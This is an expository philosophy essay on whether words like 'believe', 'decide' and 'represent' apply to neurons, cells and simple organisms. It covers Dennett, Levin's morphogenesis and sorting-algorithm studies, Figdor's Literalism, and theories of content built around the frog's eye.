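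Dennett also attacked Bennett and Hacker's method, arguing that they had studied their own habits of speech and mistaken the results for limits on what makes sense. In *Philosophy or auto-anthropology?*, he contrasted their method with the work of Patrick Hayes, who in 1978 tried to set out our everyday assumptions about liquids as a list of axioms. Hayes knew that some were wrong. If they were all true, siphons would be impossible. Likewise, Dennett thought, a careful description of how people talk about knowing may include their mistakes.

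Bennett and Hacker replied that the little girl can do things that no part of a brain can do, such as saying that Daddy is a doctor and pointing to his office when someone asks where the doctor is. They asked whether a part of a brain that "sort of" believes something has a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action. They added that a brain is "sort of" an ocean, since both are grey and wrinkled and have currents.

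Their reply works well against the analogy with the child. Her belief is incomplete because she doesn't quite understand what doctors are, but she can ask questions, act on what she thinks and be surprised. The part of the brain does none of these things. So the example shows that belief comes in degrees, but not that a part of a brain believes anything to any degree.

Bennett and Hacker also said that such descriptions explain nothing. Their example was the claim that the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, "sort of remembers" things briefly, while the neocortex is better at keeping them for a long time. That claim does sound empty, but Dennett (1993) had given a better example, about the blind spot, in *Back from the Drawing Board*.

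Each eye has a small area with no receptors, yet we don't notice a hole in what we see. Some scientists said the brain "fills in" the missing region. Dennett suggested it might just conclude that the region contains more of the same. He compared this with walking into a room papered with identical photographs of Marilyn Monroe. You see at once that they are all Marilyns, although your eyes can't make out the ones at the edge of your view. He thought the brain reaches this conclusion without drawing in the ones you can't make out.

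The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran showed people a field of bagels, with the hole of one bagel exactly in the blind spot. They saw a solid disc, which stood out from the bagels around it. Dennett admitted that he could not have predicted this, because "more of the same" might have meant either another bagel or more of the colour next to the blind spot. The result suggested that the brain had filled in the adjacent colour.

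This still left open whether the brain filled in the gap point by point. Dennett based a possible test on Bela Julesz's work on depth perception. Julesz showed each eye a field of random dots, with one patch shifted in one eye's picture, and people saw the patch at a different depth. To match the dots between the two pictures, the brain must have had information about individual dots. Scientists had assumed that it kept only a general description of the pattern by the time signals from the two eyes meet. A similar effect that depended on individual points inside the blind spot would show that the brain really fills them in.

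So "concludes" helped Dennett state a testable hypothesis, and Bennett and Hacker are too quick to say that such words contribute nothing. But the hypothesis is that the brain has one label for the whole region and no separate value for each point in it. A scientist could state this without "concludes" and run the same experiments.

### Neurons with needs of their own

In *Brainstorms*, Dennett expected the series of inner agents to end at about the level of the neuron, which he thought a simple machine could replace. He later wrote, in Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), that he had stopped "at least one step too early".

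Dennett now thought that neurons differ from computer parts, which get what they need to operate and never have to compete for it. He suspected that this explains why people feel that a computer could never care about anything. In his view, a computer doesn't have to care because nothing inside it is at risk, not because it is made of silicon. Most cells in our bodies may be in the same position, like sterile worker ants, but he thought that brain cells have to compete. Man Without Qualities' *Neuronal marketplace* (2008) quotes him asking what a neuron could "want" and answering that it wants the energy and raw materials it needs to thrive, as its single-celled ancestors did.

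Conscious Entities' *multiple drafts* points out that this was not a radical change for Dennett, who already held that many processes in the brain compete to shape what we think and say. The change doesn't bring back the infinite regress, because we can explain a neuron by its molecules, which are not agents.

But the new agents differ from the matcher. Describing the matcher's job helped to explain how the woman recognised a face because that job was part of recognising it, whereas a neuron's need for energy is not. If neurons want anything in Dennett's new sense, they want it for themselves, as employees want their wages, and we still have to explain how giving neurons what they want results in the woman recognising a face.

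It is uncertain whether neurons behave selfishly enough for this to matter. In the forum discussion *dennett on the selfish neuron etc*, one contributor suggests that many neurons die early in life, so the survivors might be the ones whose behaviour kept them alive, but doubts that neurons vary enough for this. Another replies that neurons vary considerably, but that too little selection acts on them in one lifetime for the idea to explain much beyond some brain cancers. Dennett could answer that neurons may have evolved to seek energy, which would require no selection during a person's life. But then evolution could also have made them cooperative, as he thinks it did with most of the body's other cells.

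### Cells with agendas

By 2020 Dennett was applying the intentional stance well beyond the brain. In *Cognition all the way down*, he and Michael Levin, a Tufts University biologist who studies how cells build and repair bodies, urged biologists to treat cells, tissues and organisms as "agents with agendas", even if unthinking ones (Levin and Dennett, 2020). They compared cautious biologists with twentieth-century behaviourist psychologists, and pointed out that engineers have had a respectable science of purposeful mechanisms since the 1940s.

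SelfAwarePatterns' *The beginnings of purpose* (2020) notes that they did not claim cells are conscious. Their main argument was practical. According to El Dispensador's *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), they thought bioengineers who treat cells as "dumb bricks" will try to control every detail of growing an organ, and will fail. It might be better to find out what the cells are trying to build and change that. This is a reason to talk about what cells want, but to show that such talk is true, we need evidence that a group of cells has a target. Levin's experiments on tadpoles and flatworms provide some.

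In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin reported that they had caused frog embryos to develop deformed faces, then measured the shapes and positions of the facial parts as the tadpoles grew. Over several months, the misplaced jaws and gill structures became much more normal, moving along different paths from those they take in a normal tadpole. If each part carried out a fixed series of movements, a jaw that started in the wrong place should have ended in the wrong place.

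Here the word "goal" helps a biologist predict where a misplaced jaw will go. But this experiment doesn't show that anything in the tadpole specifies a whole face. Each part might respond only to signals from its neighbours, and stop moving when those signals balance. Error correction would then happen at each part, and a normal face would result.

Adams had also found a pattern of electrical signals on the surface of early frog embryos that resembles the face that later forms. Hbar Journal's *A Cure For Mind-Blindness* calls this "electric face" a shape that the cells are modelling. The pattern could also be just a stage in producing the face. To show that it acts as a target, an experimenter would have to change it and find that the cells then built and repaired a face that matched the change.

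The flatworm experiments come closer to this. If you cut the head and tail off a planarian flatworm, the middle piece normally grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. Levin's laboratory soaked such pieces for a few days in a chemical that blocks the channels between neighbouring cells, disturbing the electrical signals between them. The laboratory reported in 2017 that about a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end.

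Weeks after the chemical had gone, researchers cut the two-headed worms again in plain water, and the middle pieces still grew two heads. No one had altered their DNA. Some of the treated worms had grown only one head and looked normal, but when the researchers cut them, some of their pieces also grew two heads. The researchers linked this hidden difference to the pattern of voltages across the worms' cells.

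Levin describes this as rewriting the worm's memory of what it should build. A sceptic can describe it as flipping a switch, since a light also stays on after you take your finger off the switch, and the switch doesn't remember anything. But the worm also restores its new state, growing two more heads after it loses both. Similarly, a thermostat keeps the room at a new temperature after you turn its dial. So there is a fairly good case that the treatment changed a target, though it may be a very simple one. Something must determine whether the worm grows one head or two, but the result gives us no reason to think that the cells have a picture of a worm.

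It is also hard to say whether this target belongs to a part or a whole, because the piece was part of one worm before the cut and grows into a whole worm afterwards. Bennett and Hacker would probably not say that either the piece or the whole worm wanted two heads.

### Numbers that sort themselves

Living cells are so complicated that a hidden mechanism might always explain their behaviour. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, therefore studied a system with no hidden mechanisms. They took three standard algorithms for sorting a list of numbers and changed them so that each number, which they called a cell, moved itself. In their version of bubble sort, for example, a cell swaps places with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that neighbour is smaller.

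Zhang and colleagues defined a goal as a state that a system has some ability to reach despite a range of challenges. As a challenge, they froze some cells. Some frozen cells could not start a swap but could still take part in one, while others could not move at all. After each sort, they counted as an error any number smaller than the number on its left. The self-moving bubble sort averaged zero errors with one frozen cell of the first kind and 2.64 with three. All the self-moving procedures made fewer errors than the ordinary ones.

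Zhang and colleagues also looked for "delayed gratification", defined as moving away from a goal in order to get closer to it later. The psychologist William James had pointed out that, unlike a person, a magnet will not go around a barrier to reach another magnet. Their score compares how much order the list loses in a temporary setback with how much it then gains. In the self-moving bubble sort, the average score rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. They concluded that the cells backtrack more when there are obstacles.

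But this result depends on how we measure distance from the goal. They counted the share of numbers that are larger than the one on their left, with the first number always passing. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, three of the four numbers pass. Bubble sort may swap the 4 and the 1, which gives 2, 1, 4, 3. Now only two pass, so the list seems to have moved away from the goal.

We could instead count all the pairs of numbers that are in the wrong order. The first list has three, since 2 comes before 1, and 4 comes before both 1 and 3. The swap leaves two. Bubble sort swaps two neighbours only when they are in the wrong order, so every swap removes exactly one such pair, whether or not some cells are frozen. By this measure, bubble sort never backtracks. A person who walks around a wall to reach a shop is different, because we can ask what she is trying to do and whether she knows that the direct way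 is blocked.

Zhang and colleagues say that their procedures have no step for checking whether a move had the desired effect, and they find it remarkable that the cells solve problems without one. But if trying requires something that registers how far the system is from its goal, nothing here is trying to sort the whole list. Each cell compares only a few numbers, and only the researchers measure the order of the list.

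Their most surprising result came from lists that mixed cells following two different procedures. No cell could detect which procedure it or its neighbours followed, yet midway through the sorting, cells with the same procedure tended to be next to each other. With bubble sort and selection sort, the share of cells next to one of their own kind rose from 0.5 to a peak of 0.72. In a comparison where the two kinds differed only in name, the peak was 0.65. The researchers wrote that the cells "act as though they have a strong affinity for each other".

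A simpler explanation, which the researchers also considered, is that the procedures work at different speeds. Selection sort needed about 1,100 swaps to put a list in order, while each of the others needed more than 2,400. If runners and walkers start a race mixed together, the runners will soon be near other runners, even though none of them is trying to be. When the researchers allowed repeated numbers, so that nothing forced equal numbers apart at the end, the clusters lasted in both mixtures that included selection sort. They said the difference in speed could explain this.

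They also wrote that the clustering can "aim for" a particular value, such as 0.69. To show this, someone would have to push the clustering above or below 0.69 and see whether it came back. Reaching a peak is not enough to show an aim, because runners in a race are also most bunched together at some moment, and that is not the aim of the race.

In the forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim objects that once each number follows its own rules, the researchers are studying a group of simple agents rather than the original procedure, and people have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that ordinary sorting programs have hidden wishes, but it is less fair to the researchers, who said openly that they had changed the procedures and also found "delayed gratification"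 in the ordinary versions.

The model could still be useful to biologists. Zhang and colleagues used it to predict that mixing stem cells from two flatworm species with different heads would produce a patchwork of tissue, with each patch resembling one of the species. Biologists could test this, and they would learn something about flatworms whether or not they describe the cells as having goals.

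Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, have since proposed to settle arguments about the intelligence of simple organisms by measuring how efficiently they search for solutions. They compare the resources an organism uses to reach a certain state with those a random search would use. This gives scientists something more definite to argue about than the word "intelligent". But a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl also gets there much faster than it would by wandering at random. Someone has to decide that the organism is searching and the marble isn't before using the number to measure the organism's intelligence.

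## Do psychological words already apply literally to neurons and simple organisms?

Dennett says that parts of a brain only "sort of" believe and decide. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that we can drop the "sort of". Biologists write in research journals that fruit flies make decisions, neurons have preferences and earthworms learn. Figdor thinks they mean these words literally, and that "decides" refers to the same capacity in a fly as in a student. She calls this view Literalism.

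Literalism is a view about what scientists mean, so it could be right even if flies never decide anything. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, a blog post about the book, Figdor allows that the science might be bad and the statements false. A biologist who said that a plant remembers a drought would then be speaking literally but wrongly, like someone who said that a man with amnesia remembers his wedding. But she thinks there is good evidence that many of these statements are true. So far she has limited her claim to living things, though she says that advances in artificial intelligence may change this.

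She treats the literal reading as the default, because researchers normally mean to state facts in their papers. She compares "decides" with "gold". People first recognised gold by how it looked, but chemists later discovered its atomic number, and a yellow metal with a different number isn't gold. Similarly, we first learned about deciding from humans, but scientists may discover what else decides. We already accept this about vision. A mantis shrimp's eyes are very unlike ours, but nobody says that it only "sort of" sees.

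### The other readings

Figdor defends the literal reading partly by arguing against its rivals. Bennett and Hacker say it makes no sense to credit part of an animal with deciding. In *2. The Evidence*, Figdor answers that they concentrated on popular accounts of neuroscience and overlooked its mathematical models, which give scientists new grounds for using the word. She also argues that a part can sometimes do what the whole does. Her example, taken from the philosopher Elliott Sober, is that planets rotate and so do the atomic nuclei inside them.

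In a review of *Pieces of Mind*, Smortchkova replies that not every property is like rotation. We explain an object's colour by how it reflects light, not by saying that it has coloured parts. Deciding could be like colour in this respect.

Someone might instead say that "the fly decided" is a metaphor. One test for metaphor is whether we can explain the sentence by adding "like". "My lawyer is a shark" means roughly that he is like a shark, but nobody would explain "My lawyer is a woman" by saying she is like one. According to García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, Figdor thinks such tests either give no clear answer about flies or work only for people who already assume that deciding is essentially human. In *1. The Problem*, Figdor says she is not defending popular books such as Dawkins's on selfish genes.

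Figdor takes more seriously the suggestion that these are technical terms, which refer to one thing in people and another in flies. *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up* discusses two versions. In the first, "decides" refers only to behaviour when the subject is a fly. In the second, it refers to something like human deciding but weaker. She objects that every reason given for treating humans as the dividing line assumes from the start that human deciding is the real kind.

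But we can sometimes give such a reason. *Dendritic Integration of Sensory Evidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, a later study of fruit flies, describes a nerve cell's "preferred" direction of change in an odour. In neuroscience, this normally means the change that makes the cell fire most. A woman can prefer tea and still drink coffee because there is no tea left, but a cell can't prefer one direction in this sense and regularly fire more for the other. So "prefers" seems to be a technical term here, and we can say so without ranking cells below people.

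Machery, in *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020), argues that most of these uses just apply existing senses of the words, possibly behaviourist ones, to new cases. If a gardener says that slugs prefer lettuce to cabbage, she may mean only that they eat the lettuce when they can get both. A biologist could say in the same sense that bacteria prefer one sugar to another, without changing any concept.

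A review of *Pieces of Mind* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that an animal's capacity might differ from ours without being a lesser version of it. Biologists discovered echolocation in bats and only later found reason to think that people have it too, though not in the same way. If fly decisions differ from ours as bat echolocation does, Figdor's argument by elimination leaves out a possibility.

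### Learning from errors

Her main evidence is that scientists can fit the same mathematical model to people and to much simpler things. One such model describes learning from prediction errors. Suppose a monkey sees a light and then sometimes gets juice. If the juice has a value of 1 and the monkey at first expects 0.5, the error when the juice comes is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expectation rises by a tenth of the error, to 0.55. If the juice comes again, the error is 0.45 and the expectation rises to 0.595. After 22 rewards in a row, it is just above 0.95.

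The temporal difference model, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in 1987, applies this idea from moment to moment. The error at each moment is the reward received, plus the new prediction of reward to come, minus the previous prediction. Once the monkey has learned that the light means juice, the prediction jumps from 0 to 1 when the light comes on, so the error is 1 before any juice arrives. When the juice arrives, it brings a reward of 1, but the prediction falls from 1 to 0, so the error is 0.

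| Moment | Before learning | After learning, with juice | After learning, without juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light comes on | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| The juice is due | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Midbrain neurons that release dopamine show the same pattern. *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds* (Gamboa 2023) describes the recordings from monkeys on which Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague based their 1997 theory of these neurons. An unexpected reward made the neurons more active. As the monkeys learned that a signal came before the reward, the neurons responded less to the reward and began to respond to the signal. When a trained monkey expected a reward and didn't get it, the neurons became less active. Other researchers have since found the same in rodents and people.

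In 2001 Roland Suri and Schultz trained an artificial neural network with the temporal difference model, under the same conditions as earlier monkey experiments, and compared its signals with the recordings from those experiments. The network's error signal resembled the activity of the dopamine neurons. Its prediction signal resembled activity in the cortex and the striatum, a region deeper in the brain. In one part of the striatum, neurons became more active at the signal before the reward, and their activity kept rising until the reward came, as the network's prediction did. Figdor concluded that populations of neurons "learn to predict future rewards" in a sense quantitatively similar to the one that applies to people and rats.

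If we take the words from the model, though, a dopamine neuron signals the difference between the juice and an expectation carried by neurons elsewhere, so it doesn't itself expect juice. Only a large network that includes both kinds of neuron does everything the model describes. Figdor can accept this, since she wrote about populations. But the model's fit is then less surprising, because the network is a large part of what makes the monkey able to learn. We could say instead that the monkey expects juice and that these neurons enable it to do so.

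### Choosing between two smells

Figdor's other example is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff developed to describe quick choices between two options. In a typical experiment, a student says whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. The model assumes that evidence builds up in a running total that starts at 0. The total tends to drift towards the correct answer, while random noise pushes it up and down. When it reaches an upper or lower boundary, the student makes the corresponding choice. Her response time also includes the time she needs to see the dots and press the key.

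If the boundaries are at plus and minus *a*, the drift is *v* and the noise is 1, the chance of reaching the right boundary first is 1/(1 + e^(−2av)). When *a* and *v* are both 1, this is about 88 per cent. Dots that are harder to read reduce the drift. A student who wants to be more careful can move the boundaries further apart, which makes her more accurate but slower.

| Drift | Boundaries | Right choices | Average decision time |
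|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | ±1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | ±2 | 98% | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | ±2 | 88% | 3.05 |

In 2014 Shamik DasGupta and colleagues applied this model to fruit flies. They trained flies to choose the stronger of two concentrations of an odour and then tested them with different pairs, as Drayson (2020) describes in *Why I am not a Literalist*. The model predicts that flies will accumulate evidence more slowly and make more mistakes when the concentrations are more alike, which is what the researchers found. Flies with a mutation in a gene called *FoxP* took longer to choose than normal flies but were about as accurate. The table shows one way the model can produce this result. Halving the drift and doubling the boundaries leaves accuracy at 88 per cent but makes the choice take four times as long.

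Figdor thinks the fit helps to justify saying that flies accumulate evidence and decide. In a 2020 reply to critics, which Gamboa quotes, she called the fit "an excellent source of confirmatory evidence".

### What does a shared equation show?

Very different things can obey the same equation. A 1-kilogram weight on a spring with a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre goes up and down about once every 3.1 seconds, and the charge in a circuit with a 1-henry coil and a quarter-farad capacitor goes back and forth in the same time. Physicists rightly say that both oscillate, but the circuit isn't stretchy. The equation shows only that the two share the pattern it describes. Figdor's argument therefore works only if deciding is more like oscillating than like being stretchy.

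Drayson makes a similar objection with traffic. Engineers use the equations for liquids to predict how cars will flow, but traffic isn't a liquid. Figdor's own example of a model that spread to new subjects is the Lotka-Volterra model of predators and prey, which scientists first applied to fish in the Adriatic. Others have used it for foxes and rabbits, and for wages and jobs, without concluding that wages literally prey on jobs.

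Figdor answers this by distinguishing a model's equations from its construal, which is what the scientists take the symbols to stand for. Economists who borrowed the predator equations gave the symbols a new meaning, but the fly researchers kept the old one, so "decision time" still means the time taken to decide. She supports this with a version of a familiar argument about other people. My choices come from my decision-making, and a model of them also fits other people's choices. It is simpler to suppose that they decide too than that I am unique. She thinks anyone who accepts this argument should also accept it about flies.

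But the argument then depends on whether the researchers were right to keep the psychological words, which can't be settled from the equations. Drayson points out that modellers' intentions are not generally enough to settle what a model represents. García Rodríguez goes further and accuses Figdor of begging the question. Figdor herself says that the fly study "did not aim to show that fruit flies make decisions". The researchers assumed that flies make decisions and asked whether the mutation affected how they make them.

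Figdor (2020) responded to this charge in *Beyond the human standard in the cognitive domain*. According to García Rodríguez (2020), in *Reply to Figdor*, she said that her case rests mainly on how scientists extend models, and that scientists can't be blamed for assuming that flies decide. He answered that he wasn't blaming scientists, who may assume this while they study something else, but that a philosopher who asks whether flies can literally decide isn't entitled to assume it. This seems right, though it applies more to Figdor's claim that what scientists say is true than to her claim about what they mean.

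We can also apply the drift-diffusion model to a speck of dust, which plainly doesn't decide. A slow current between two walls carries the speck towards one of them while molecules knock it about at random. With a drift of 1, noise of 1 and the walls one unit away on either side, about 88 per cent of such specks would reach the wall they were drifting towards before the other one. Figdor considers a similar case, in which the model fits a body of water. She says the fit would be some evidence that the water decides, but that scientists would have good reasons to reject the conclusion.

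Drayson thinks scientists have such reasons in the case of flies too, because other models of human decisions don't fit flies. Those models include steps such as identifying a goal, recalling the options and picking a strategy. Figdor replies that this treats very elaborate human reasoning as the standard for deciding. She has a point, because a student who presses a key within a second may not go through those steps either, and we still say the student decided.

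A better reply to the dust example is that flies differ from dust in ways that aren't in the equation. The fly's drift depends on the odours it smells, it has learned which of them to go for, and it can choose the wrong one. These differences make it reasonable to say that the fly decides.

Gamboa also argues that a model can fit behaviour without describing what produces it. Snell's law predicts how much light will bend when it enters water, but doesn't explain why it bends. Likewise, a model could predict choices without describing any process of deciding. Even when a model does describe a process, other models may fit the behaviour equally well. Schall (2019) notes that models of response times with different structures can make indistinguishable predictions. For example, one model may keep a single total in which evidence for "left" counts against "right", while another keeps a separate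 total for each option, and the first to reach a threshold determines the choice. Gamboa concludes that a good fit to behaviour is not, on its own, strong evidence for any particular mental process.

Besides fitting behaviour, the later fly study compared decision times with the activity of certain nerve cells. To get the decision times, the researchers subtracted from each reaction time the roughly 1.3 seconds they estimated had nothing to do with the decision. Most of that was walking, since a fly moving at 3 millimetres a second had to cover about 4 millimetres to reach its turning point and come back. The average delay before the cells first fired predicted the decision times of both normal and mutant flies, at every level of difficulty. This is some evidence of a process inside the fly that corresponds to reaching a boundary.

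This supports Figdor's view of flies more than of neurons. If a cell decides whenever its voltage builds up to a threshold and it fires, nearly every neuron is deciding all day, including those that keep us breathing. It seems better to say that the fly decides and that its cells' firing is part of how it decides.

More recent work also suggests that "decision" may not refer to just one process, even in flies. *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila* (2025) treats both a fly's choice among these activities and how long it groomed before switching as decision-making. Flies with one *FoxP* mutation groomed for longer at a time, but the researchers could not confirm the effect with a second mutation, the one that slowed choices in the odour study. So the gene that affects one kind of fly decision may not affect another.

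García Rodríguez suggests that deciding may have no core that all cases share, just as some fruits are sweet and some are not. A fly could then literally be a decision-maker, though an untypical one, just as a cucumber is literally a fruit. By his account, Figdor accepts this idea and thinks it compatible with Literalism. If deciding has no such core, the comparison with gold was misleading, because a test of atomic number can settle whether a ring is gold, but fitting one model can't settle whether something decides.

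### Should we worry about hurting neurons?

If flies and neurons really have some of our mental capacities, we might owe them some moral consideration. Figdor accepts that her view could change what we think about this, but not quickly. In the book, she says a being's moral status, meaning how much it matters morally for its own sake, could depend on what is special about the human form of a capacity rather than on what people share with flies. In the longer term, she expects and welcomes a move away from treating human beings as the moral standard. Smortchkova finds this answer underwhelming. She thinks that if other living things really have these capacities, and scientists haven't merely changed the meanings of words, the case for giving them moral status is already stronger.

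Figdor (2020), in *Relationship between cognition and moral status needs overhaul*, proposes starting with how we may treat a being rather than with its rank. All beings that can suffer might deserve equal consideration of their suffering. But we might be justified in experimenting on one group but not in killing it, and in killing another but not in experimenting on it. These groups need not correspond to species.

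Schwitzgebel, in *Against the Mind-Package View of Minds* (2019), supports Figdor by arguing that something can have some mental capacities without having others. Scientists might find that something has memories or preferences but have no reason to think it has feelings. On this view, we can accept that a fly decides and still ask whether it suffers. We can't tell from either of the two models. When the juice doesn't come, the model gives an error of −1 and the dopamine neurons become less active, but this is no evidence that the neurons are disappointed.

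Suffering may not be the only thing that matters morally, however. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that philosophers still disagree about whether a being has to be conscious to have moral status. Someone who thinks that wanting or preferring is enough needs to know whether a neuron's "preference" is a preference in the relevant sense. If it is, then on this view a surgeon who removes a small piece of brain tissue has to consider the neurons in it as well as the patient.

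## Can a state inside a system have content without a subject that understands it?

Many philosophers and scientists deny that neurons know, want or decide anything, but accept that neural activity represents something. These views are compatible because to say that a neuron's state represents something is only to say that the state has content, and so can be correct or mistaken, not that the neuron itself knows or wants anything.

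A printed recipe gets its content from the people who write and read it. Nobody writes or reads the signals in a frog's optic nerve, so anyone who says those signals have content must explain where it comes from.

### The frog and the photograph

Philosophers often discuss this problem using an experiment from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959). Lettvin and colleagues recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while moving objects in front of its eye. Earlier researchers had mostly used spots of light, which the paper compares to flashing lights at a man who reports on clouds in code, in the hope of learning his code.

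They found four main groups of fibres. One responds to sharp edges, one to moving edges and one to dimming. The fourth group, which they called convexity detectors, responds to small dark objects with a curved or pointed outline. Each of these fibres covers a patch of the scene perhaps 7 degrees across. When a dark square 8 degrees wide moved through such a patch, the fibre responded if a corner went first but not if a straight side did.

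The researchers also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, and a convexity detector did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, it responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, it stopped responding.

The frog's behaviour fits these results fairly well. It leaps at anything of the right size that moves like an insect or a worm, and it will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. Philosophers usually assume that the signal from these fibres makes the frog snap, although the real frog's brain combines several kinds of signal. On that assumption, the signal might mean that there is a fly, or food, or just a small dark moving thing. Which of these it means determines when the signal is wrong.

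| What passes the frog's eye | "Small dark moving thing" | "Food" | "Fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small edible beetle | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| A black bead | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| Nothing, but the fibres fire anyway | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

The frog snaps in all four cases, so we can't choose between the columns by watching it. We also can't say that the signal means whatever causes it, because then beads would become part of its meaning as soon as one set it off, and the signal could never be wrong.

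### Dretske and the function of indicating

Fred Dretske's solution begins with what he called indication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, one thing indicates another in his sense if, under normal background conditions, the second is certain given the first. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door. If squirrels began ringing doorbells because people had started making them out of nuts, a ringing doorbell would no longer indicate that someone was there.

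Indication can't be mistaken, so Dretske added the notion of function to explain how a state can misrepresent. On his account, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. It acquires that function when evolution or learning recruits it because it indicates that thing. It can then misrepresent by failing to perform its function, just as a heart can fail to pump.

Suppose the signal occurred 1,000 times in the frog's ancestors, 900 times because of food and 100 times because of floating seeds. It never indicated food in the strict sense, because food was only 90 per cent likely. It did indicate small dark moving things, so on Dretske's theory that is what it should mean, and a frog that snaps at a bead has not received a false signal. If there had been no seeds, the signal would have indicated both food and small dark moving things, and the theory would give us no way to choose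 between them.

Dretske himself saw this problem in some ocean bacteria that die in oxygen. Tiny magnets inside the bacteria line up with the earth's magnetic field and so direct them down into oxygen-free mud. If you hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like a mistake about where the mud is, but the magnets worked correctly if their function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

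In 1986 Dretske proposed that only a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing has states with definite content. If a frog could learn to recognise flies by their buzz, and later by some other cue, no fixed list of cues would cover everything its signal responded to. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that learning stops when the animal dies, and the list is then complete. Dretske later stopped requiring this ability for content in general, but still required it for content that explains behaviour. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) concluded that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although he thought the failure gave some guidance towards a better theory.

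### Millikan and the user of the signal

Ruth Millikan looks at what uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. *Teleosemantics*, by the philosopher David Papineau, illustrates her idea with monkeys that have different alarm calls for different predators. They run into trees on hearing one call, look up on hearing another, and look down on hearing a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because these responses help the monkeys survive when those predators are present.

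The consumer of the frog's signal is the system that makes the frog snap. This system evolved because it fed the frog's ancestors, which it could do only when there was food where they snapped. So the signal means that there is food there, and it is false when the bead triggers it. Biologists who say that DNA has content appeal to selection in a similar way.

Millikan doesn't require the signal to be reliable. The 100 floating seeds make no difference on her account, and 900 wouldn't either, as long as the remaining meals explain why the system evolved. A beaver's tail slap on the water warns other beavers of danger, even if many slaps are false alarms.

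Critics object that frogs needed more than food to benefit from catching a fly. The fly also had to be uninfected, and no crow could be about to eat the frog. If the signal's content includes every such condition, the signal means something absurdly long, such as "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan can exclude gravity and oxygen because they don't vary with the signal, but infections and crows do vary.

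Paul Pietroski's objection uses imaginary animals called kimu. A mutation gives them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. They climb a hill every morning to look at something red, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps them avoid these predators. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are no snorf here. But if you put a red flag among some snorf, the kimu will happily join them, and a kimu might not recognise a snorf standing in front of it.

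Millikan accepts this consequence. She asks how else an animal could represent food as food, since nutritional value is invisible. This is a fair reply about food, but it leaves her with a poor explanation of why the kimu run towards the flag.

Karen Neander reaches the opposite conclusion about the frog. Collier summarises her theory in *Seeing Past Causes*: a state represents a feature if the state's function is to be caused by that feature. A fly's size, darkness and movement affect the frog's eye, but its food value doesn't, so on this view the signal means something small, dark and moving. This fits the way vision scientists work, since they usually explain how an animal picks out visible features before they ask how it recognises anything else. Frances Egan points out in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander limited her theory to simple states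 that don't involve concepts.

### Shea and the task

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea tried to combine the advantages of these theories. He starts with a task, an outcome that a system achieves in a range of circumstances and tends to produce because of evolution, learning or its own survival. He then looks for a relation between the system's inner states and the world that explains how the system achieves that outcome. The relation may be a correlation, or a match in structure like that between a map and a town. The content is whatever figures directly in the explanation.

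The frog's task is to catch food. Its signal correlates both with small dark moving things and with food, but the first correlation explains the frog's success only because such things are usually food. Shea's test therefore favours something like "food at that place" as the content, which makes the signal false when the bead triggers it. Like Millikan, Shea can allow many false alarms. But he requires a correlation that the system exploits, whereas she requires only that the signal matched the world on the occasions that mattered.

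The dispute continues, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the frog's kind of indeterminacy as a leading reason to think the whole project might fail. But perhaps we should not expect a frog's signal to match any English word exactly. In all three columns of the table, the signal is mistaken when the fibres fire at nothing, so it could have a vague content and still be wrong sometimes.

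### Who gets the message?

McDowell, in *The Content of Perceptual Experience* (2002, first published in 1994), thinks these theories look for content in the wrong place. He accepts that a frog literally learns about its surroundings but denies that its eye or brain is literally informed of anything.

Dennett reported a suggestion that Lettvin and colleagues should have written about what the frog's eye tells the frog. McDowell prefers their original title, "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain", as a metaphor. Scientists describe the eye as sending messages to the part of the brain that controls movement. If the frog learned about flies by receiving such messages, it would have to look inside itself to find out about the pond, which McDowell calls "merely ludicrous". He holds that the frog sees the pond and that its eyes enable it to do so.

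He borrows Dennett's distinction between syntactic and semantic engines. The frog's visual system processes signals according to their physical structure, and the signals have no meaning for it, so it is a syntactic engine. The frog is a semantic engine because it copes with its surroundings and learns facts about them.

McDowell agrees that scientists may need to talk of content in the frog's brain. They use it to explain what enables the frog to learn things, but he thinks they can't use it to explain what learning something consists in. Bennett and Hacker similarly distinguished a rat's knowledge of a maze from the brain changes that this knowledge depends on.

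He also lets physiologists correct what we say about the frog, such as that it sees bugs. Its eye reacts to any small moving speck, so he says the frog learns at most that something bug-like is there. If we credited it with less, we could hardly say it was in touch with its surroundings at all.

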